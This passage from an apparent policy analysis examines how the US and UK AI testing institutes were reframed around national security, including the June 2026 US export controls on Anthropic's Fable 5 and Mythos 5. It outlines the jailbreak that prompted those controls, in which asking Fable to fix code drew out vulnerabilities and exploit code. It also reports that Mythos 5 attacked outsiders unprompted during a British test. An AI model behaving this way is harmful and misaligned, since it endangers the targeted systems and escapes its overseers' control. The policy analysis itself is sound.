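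There is no sign that any of these moves changed a test. The worry is about smaller effects. A tester might share a former team's assumptions about which risks are serious, or avoid a quarrel with a developer in the hope of a job there. The benefits are easier to see. Someone who has trained a large model knows where a developer might cut corners and can tell when an excuse for a bad result is nonsense.

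A ban on hiring former company staff would probably do more harm than good, because the testers would then have to rely on the companies to explain their own products. Both bodies could instead keep such staff off tests of a recent employer's products and make them wait before joining a company they had tested. The Burns episode did not settle the matter, because the government announced no general rule afterwards.

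Funding can create a similar tie. Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the Alignment Project, the UK institute's grant program. Their money pays for outside research, not the institute's own tests, and researchers would have less to spend without it. But if the institute wants the program to grow, it has another reason to stay on good terms with two companies it examines.

### Security agencies

The UK institute's partners in defense and intelligence share knowledge with it and probably influence which risks it studies first. But the institute runs its own tests and has published results on models' hacking abilities under its own name, even for Mythos Preview, so it seems to have stayed fairly independent of the agencies since its name changed.

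The US center had a similar relationship with the agencies in 2024, when it led and they advised. The executive order of June 2026 reversed those roles for hacking, and four months later the director of national intelligence became head of the government's AI task force. Security framing affected this aspect of independence most clearly.

As far as outsiders can tell, the loss is limited to hacking. The center still tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. The NSA partnership that Budd wanted would be odd at present, because it would join one of the world's largest intelligence agencies with an office that has $10 million and no permanent director.

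### What $10 million buys

The US center's budget is about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press, which would put the UK budget at around $80 million a year. The US center has less money even though most of the leading developers are American. The UK institute's Alignment Project alone has £27 million for grants, partly supplied by outside partners, which is more than three times the US center's annual budget.

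If a skilled tester costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, travel or test sets that developers have not seen. The UK institute has more than 100 technical researchers. The US center makes up some of the difference by borrowing specialists from other agencies, but those agencies can take them back.

Lack of money also weakens the other kinds of independence. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a tester who holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends a computing facility that is disconnected from outside networks and defended against attacks by foreign states. It warns that if the center hosted models without such a facility, the risk of theft would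 be unacceptable. The center would then have to run these tests on the developer's machines, where the developer can watch, or in another department's laboratory.

The facility could be fairly small, and its main expense would be security. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for testing, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train the largest version of Llama 3.1.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more support and more money, which the center needs. The company may sincerely want the center that tests its models to be competent. It may also prefer a single federal office with voluntary agreements to a set of state laws with fines.

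### Proposals to put the testers into law

Neither body has a firm basis in statute. Lutnick set the US center's six tasks in a press statement, and a successor could replace them by issuing another. In Britain, Burnham could abolish the institute's parent department and move the institute without asking Parliament to change any law about it.

In November 2024, three months before the renaming, Kyle promised to legislate to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which a ministry would fund but not run from day to day. These changes would have made the institute more independent of both developers and ministers. Two years later it was still part of a government department, and the July 2026 move had brought it closer to the prime minister.

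By mid-2025, members of both parties had introduced bills in both houses of Congress to authorize the US center in law, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Authorization would make the center harder to close and could fix its main tasks, so that a commerce secretary could no longer rewrite all of them alone. It would not guarantee money, because Congress decides on spending separately each year. It would give the center access to unreleased models only if the law also required developers to provide it. Representative Trahan's bill, for a civilian-led system, is aimed more at the balance between civilian officials and the NSA.

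The Federation's memo goes much further than authorization and proposes an enlarged center, "CAISI+", inside the Commerce Department, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the lowest running cost is almost seven times the current budget. The center's tests would explicitly cover deception and power-seeking by models, so it would no longer have to argue that loss of control counts as a "demonstrable" risk.

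By law, the director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks. In an emergency, the director could warn the president directly and call meetings of senior national security officials. The memo thus supports closeness to the White House but adds checks. Congress would authorize the center for five years and receive annual reports. After three years, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would assess the center's work, and the National Academies would review the scientific quality of its tests.

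These checks would have made it harder for the center to quietly stop publishing, because it would have had to report to Congress every year. But the memo gives the director no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so a president could still replace the director within days. The memo also makes the center's importance depend more on national security, because its special powers would apply to national security threats. An adviser who gains influence by declaring an AI threat may become too quick to see one.

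On access, the memo proposes starting with the existing voluntary agreements and asking the White House to study whether the center needs powers to demand documents, collect incident reports or examine models. A legal right to examine models would be the most important change for both countries. Without it, a tester with secure funding and a protected director could write freely about the models it received, but a developer with something to hide could withhold its next model.

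## How security framing works without a declared emergency

Neither government has a legal right to examine a new AI model before its release, but the United States can restrict one afterwards. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models three days after their launch, and the company withdrew both worldwide. Neither President Trump nor any British prime minister had declared an emergency over AI. This fits poorly with the best-known theory of security framing (here, presenting AI risk mainly as a matter of national security and crime), which predicts that emergency measures will follow such framing.

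### Declared threats and routine work

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. It starts from the idea that some statements change the world as well as describe it, as a wedding vow does. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the steps. Someone with authority, usually in government, declares a threat to the survival of the state or of something else people value. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take emergency measures that normal rules would forbid. If it does not, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". The outcome does not depend on the real size of the danger. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but only terrorism led governments to suspend civil rights and go to war.

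The theory is vague about who the audience is and how to tell whether it has agreed. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, describes one attempt to fix this by separating moral support from a formal mandate. In 2003 Tony Blair lacked public support for invading Iraq, but the formal mandate he won from Parliament was enough for him to go ahead.

Didier Bigo, a political sociologist, looks for security instead in the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence staff. These professionals group problems such as migration, drug trafficking and terrorism together and treat them all with the same tools, without any leader having to persuade the public of anything. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), which Bigo wrote with four others, argues that people often speak about security without using the language of exception or emergency. Tugba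 Basaran, one of his co-authors, has shown that states create even harsh policies, such as special waiting zones in airports, through ordinary laws.

The two accounts predict different things about government testing of AI:

| | Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde | Bigo and his co-authors | Events of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Leaders declare AI a threat to survival | Officials add AI to their existing list of threats | Officials grouped AI with cyberattacks, weapons and crime |
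| Persuasion | An audience accepts the need for emergency measures | Nobody has to persuade the public | Neither legislature voted on the changes |
| Measures | Steps outside the normal rules | Ordinary laws, partnerships and procedures | Announcements, agreements, an executive order and a licensing letter |
| Who gains | Leaders with special powers | Security professionals | The NSA and Britain's defense laboratory gained roles |

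Bigo's account fits better. Under the 1998 theory, a claim meant to justify an exceptional measure should come before it, but the most dramatic language came as a measure was being lifted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on 30 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department lifted its export controls. However, Bigo's account is easier to satisfy because almost anything a ministry does can count as routine, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

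Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied these ideas to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They coded 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press, and found two ways of treating AI as a security matter. Threat-based texts name an adversary and justify exceptional steps, including secrecy. Risk-based texts describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions and regulation. In Biden's 2023 executive order, regulation accounted for about 20% of the coded passages and militarization for under 2%. In a 2019 report by a national security commission on AI, which mentioned China 696 times, regulation accounted for about 3% and militarization for about 11%.

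These are word counts from a small sample, and the paper describes its evidence on differences between the Trump and Biden administrations as inconclusive. But the distinction is useful for comparing the institutes' mandates. Kyle's letter of February 2025 mostly treats AI as a risk to study and reduce, although it also names attackers. Two of the six tasks on Lutnick's list involve adversaries. Both men framed AI in terms of security, but a difference in how they did so could matter more than their shared use of the word.

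Bigo argues in the journal *Foucault Studies* that talk of AI replacing the human species serves to continue "the same practices of power". That is too sweeping as a description of the British institute, whose research on loss of control has led to alignment tests and grants for outside scientists rather than new police powers.

### Which powers need an emergency

Governments could change AI testing without an emergency because most of what they did needed no special power:

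| Tool | Use in AI policy | Hold over developers | Declared emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial announcement | The institutes' 2025 mandates | None | Not needed |
| Voluntary agreement | Access to unreleased models | Whatever the company accepts | Not needed |
| Executive order on ordinary presidential authority | The NSA's classified review | Instructs agencies only | Not needed |
| Defense Production Act | Biden's 2023 reporting rule | Compulsory reports | Not needed |
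| Export Control Reform Act | The June 2026 controls | Compulsory licenses, with penalties | Not needed |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | None of the changes to testing | Can block dealings with foreigners | Needed |

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, but it cannot compel private companies unless a law gives the president power over them. In Executive Order 14409, Trump could therefore offer developers a review by the NSA, but he would have needed other legal authority to require it.

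Under the 1977 emergency powers act, by contrast, a president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. After an older export statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept American export controls in force under this law by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the Commerce Department standing authority over exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

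That history supports Basaran's argument about ordinary laws. For 17 years the government needed a declared emergency to run its export controls, and then Congress made a similar power permanent. So the lack of an emergency declaration in June 2026 is weak evidence of how drastic the government's action was.

British ministers used only announcements and voluntary agreements, so the question of emergency powers did not arise.

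### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for cyber defense.

In its *Statement on the US government directive* of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that its own teams had already worked with the US government, the UK institute and private organizations to test Fable's safeguards, and that together they had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not name the American agency that took part.

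The government's concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In response, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

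At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

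The letter's wording also covered the British testers who had helped examine the safeguards a few weeks earlier. Anthropic would have needed a license to let them continue unless they were American nationals or had an exemption.

#### The legal authority

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a license because its product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

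Letters of this kind are common. The department regularly sends them to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. They are private and often precede public rules. But this one went much further than usual, in three ways:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code.
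- It counted remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none.
- It used a provision about the military intelligence services of particular countries to restrict every foreigner in the world.

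An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But that fear makes the license requirement's worldwide scope hard to justify, since a British hospital needed the same license as a Russian spy agency and an American criminal needed none.

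#### The evidence

The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government at first supplied its evidence only verbally. Anthropic then tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

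Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others shared its view. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* called it an "oddity" of the decision that nobody seemed to think the reported abilities were cutting-edge.

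The government's best defense is that a small jailbreak can be an early sign of a larger one. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using a model that could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and officials could not learn over a weekend how much more the technique could unlock. That would justify an urgent investigation and perhaps a short pause, but not leaving the company to guess what the evidence was.

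#### How the controls ended

In a second letter, sent on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but Fable stayed offline.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. The US center tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that the center's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the finding about the old safeguards counts against the order, which the center's own department had issued. The center is not known to have published its own report.

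Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic also promised officials wider early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government tests.

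As far as outsiders can tell, government testers played a larger part in ending the controls than in starting them. They also gained from the dispute, because a developer promised more access than any law required. The promise was formally voluntary, but the company made it after losing its best products for more than two weeks and knew it could lose them again.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", a commercial model. Trump's executive order at the start of June had ruled out mandatory licensing only for the order's own review, so it did not prevent the administration from approving the model at the end of the month.

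The episode partly fits each theory. Lutnick used a standing law and an ordinary type of letter, as Bigo and Basaran would expect. But he stretched them to do something the government had never done, which is closer to the exceptional measure that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe. No public audience had to agree to it in advance.

### Rival explanations for the change in testing

Security framing is one of several possible causes of the changes at the two institutes. Three alternatives can be tested against the order of events and the difference between the two countries, though two countries are a very small sample.

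#### They were always security bodies

On this view, the new names only described work the institutes were already doing, such as the misuse tests of 2024 and the partnerships with security agencies. When Anthropic described its government partnerships in June 2026, it cited nearly two years of earlier collaboration on testing, which began before the institutes were renamed and continued afterwards.

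The view that the institutes were always part of the security state explains very well why the hacking and biology tests continued. It doesn't explain why British ministers excluded bias or why the NSA moved from adviser to decision-maker, since neither change would have been needed if the view were right.

#### Deregulation and disputes over speech

This is the strongest of the three explanations for the American change of June 2025. NIST had reportedly dropped fairness from its agreement with outside researchers by March, three months before Lutnick gave the center its security-focused mandate, so the mandate cannot have caused that. Lutnick's complaints about censorship and the task he gave the center of opposing foreign regulation also support this explanation.

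Britain is a useful comparison because it had no change of government. Kyle was technology secretary both before Trump returned to office and when he renamed the institute. A domestic campaign against regulation does not explain what he did. He may have wanted to please Washington, but copying the Americans would not have required him to keep the risk of losing control of AI in the institute's mandate.

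Security framing can also support deregulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies used this argument when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI policy. Amazon, for instance, wrote that open markets and technological dynamism best served the country's security.

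But security framing can also protect testing from the same politics. CyberScoop pointed out that Vance mocked AI safety rules in Europe in 2025 while the administration quietly kept up voluntary security tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration needed a reason to keep a testing body that Biden had created, and national security provided one. That reason applied more to hacking and weapons than to bias, which helps explain which parts of the US center's work survived the administration's hostility to regulation.

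#### The jump in hacking ability

The new ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview explains the timing of the NSA's classified review better than the renamings do. Executive Order 14409 came eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model and a year after the US center received its new mandate. If the renamings had produced the review, it should have followed them fairly soon, but nothing like it appeared during that year.

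It does not explain the form of the response, since the UK institute tested the same model and published its results, while the US government chose secrecy. The UK had put "security" in its institute's name and was still the more open of the two, which counts against the idea that the label drives secrecy.

Other differences between the countries could account for this. The main developers are American, the NSA is much larger than any British counterpart, and London lacks Washington's legal power over companies. But a government that sees a hacking model mainly as a military and intelligence problem will turn to the agencies that handle those. Officials who saw it as a product safety problem might have asked the US center to publish minimum standards.

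#### What security framing adds

Security framing had its clearest effect through the law. The provisions Lutnick used require a risk to national security or a danger from foreign military intelligence. He could not have used them against a model that gave biased hiring advice or flattered depressed teenagers, however much harm it did. In the United States, calling a risk a national security issue can therefore give officials powers they would lack if they called it a consumer protection issue. That gives them a reason to use the security framing even when they are not trying to frighten anyone.

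The export controls also have a rival explanation, the government's feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling it out again. But officials were also asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month, so their worry about hacking went beyond one company. OpenAI complied, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. His resistance could explain why the government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request just as well as the older feud could.

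### The case against putting security first

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute make the most thorough argument that security is absorbing safety. They mainly criticize AI companies and AI safety organizations, and mention the UK institute only in passing, but their argument applies to both governments' testing institutes.

In engineering, safety means keeping a system from harming people or its surroundings in a particular use. Society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show that the system stays within that limit. The most demanding class of safety equipment must fail in only 0.001% to 0.01% of the cases where it is needed. Khlaaf and West argue that the AI field has replaced this process with general tests of what a model can do, and that it uses the old vocabulary ("safety case", "red-teaming")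 to make those tests sound equally rigorous. They compare this to approving "vehicles" in general, whereas aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design for specific conditions.

They call the result "safety revisionism" and think that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards would produce more security failures. Talk of an arms race with China encourages armed forces to adopt AI systems quickly, and general tests make those systems seem more thoroughly checked than they are. A commercial model's training data may contain personal information that helps an enemy choose targets, and an attacker who corrupts the model's supply chain can reach the military systems connected to it.

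The criticism of general tests is sound. A score on a hacking challenge does not show that a model is fit to help run a power station, and an official who thinks it does will make bad decisions. But the criticism applies equally to the institutes' tests in 2024, before either institute was renamed. They were already testing capabilities then, so having "safety" in their names had not been enough to make them adopt the engineering method.

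Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they treat the danger from a model's own behavior as speculation. Fifteen months after they wrote in April 2025, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a British test without being asked to.

Khlaaf and West's point about thresholds has held up best. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and held that experts in a democracy should measure risks while society decides which ones to accept. When Lutnick acted against Fable, no government had decided how well an AI model must resist jailbreaks. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to step in, and proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily people can find it. With a public standard of this kind, both sides could have argued about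 something other than the government's word. But the companies are drafting it themselves, and Khlaaf and West think they should not have that role.

Others object to the effect on government. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He had found Biden's proposed rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in law.

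Security measures can also make other countries feel less secure. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that national framing can encourage a race in which governments take less care and find it harder to reach agreements. If Europe responds to the export controls by rushing to build rival models, the controls will have helped spread the dangerous ability they were meant to contain.

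### The case for security framing

A defender of the security framing can point out that the US center and its TRAINS taskforce both outlasted the Biden administration. The defender can argue that their work continued because it concerned weapons and cyberattacks, when a new government might otherwise have dismissed it as a predecessor's project. A similar argument applies to the British work on loss of control.

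Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a more general version of this argument, although they prefer ordinary regulation in the long run. A government can act on a national threat more easily than it can negotiate a global agreement, and the measures it takes for its own security may also protect other countries. If a state requires developers to limit how much their models help with biological weapons, people everywhere are a little safer. The United States gave up its biological weapons program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its enemies, and a global treaty banning them followed. AI policy could follow a similar path if governments worry more about what the models might do than about which country builds them first.

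The evidence that security framing brings durable support is mixed. The framing may have preserved the US center's testing role, but it did little for the center's budget, leadership or freedom to publish. The UK institute is far better off, but it already was before it was called a security institute.

The more practical benefit is access to classified expertise. People who hold state secrets about weapons or hacking will share them more readily with a body whose work they see as part of their own field.

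That benefit is possible without putting the security agency in charge. The NSA already advised the US center when it was still called a safety institute. The 2026 arrangement gives the NSA's knowledge more weight in hacking tests, but doesn't guarantee the civilian center access to what the agency learns. A tester at the center who wants to know why a model crossed the threshold may have to ask the NSA, which has no obligation to answer.
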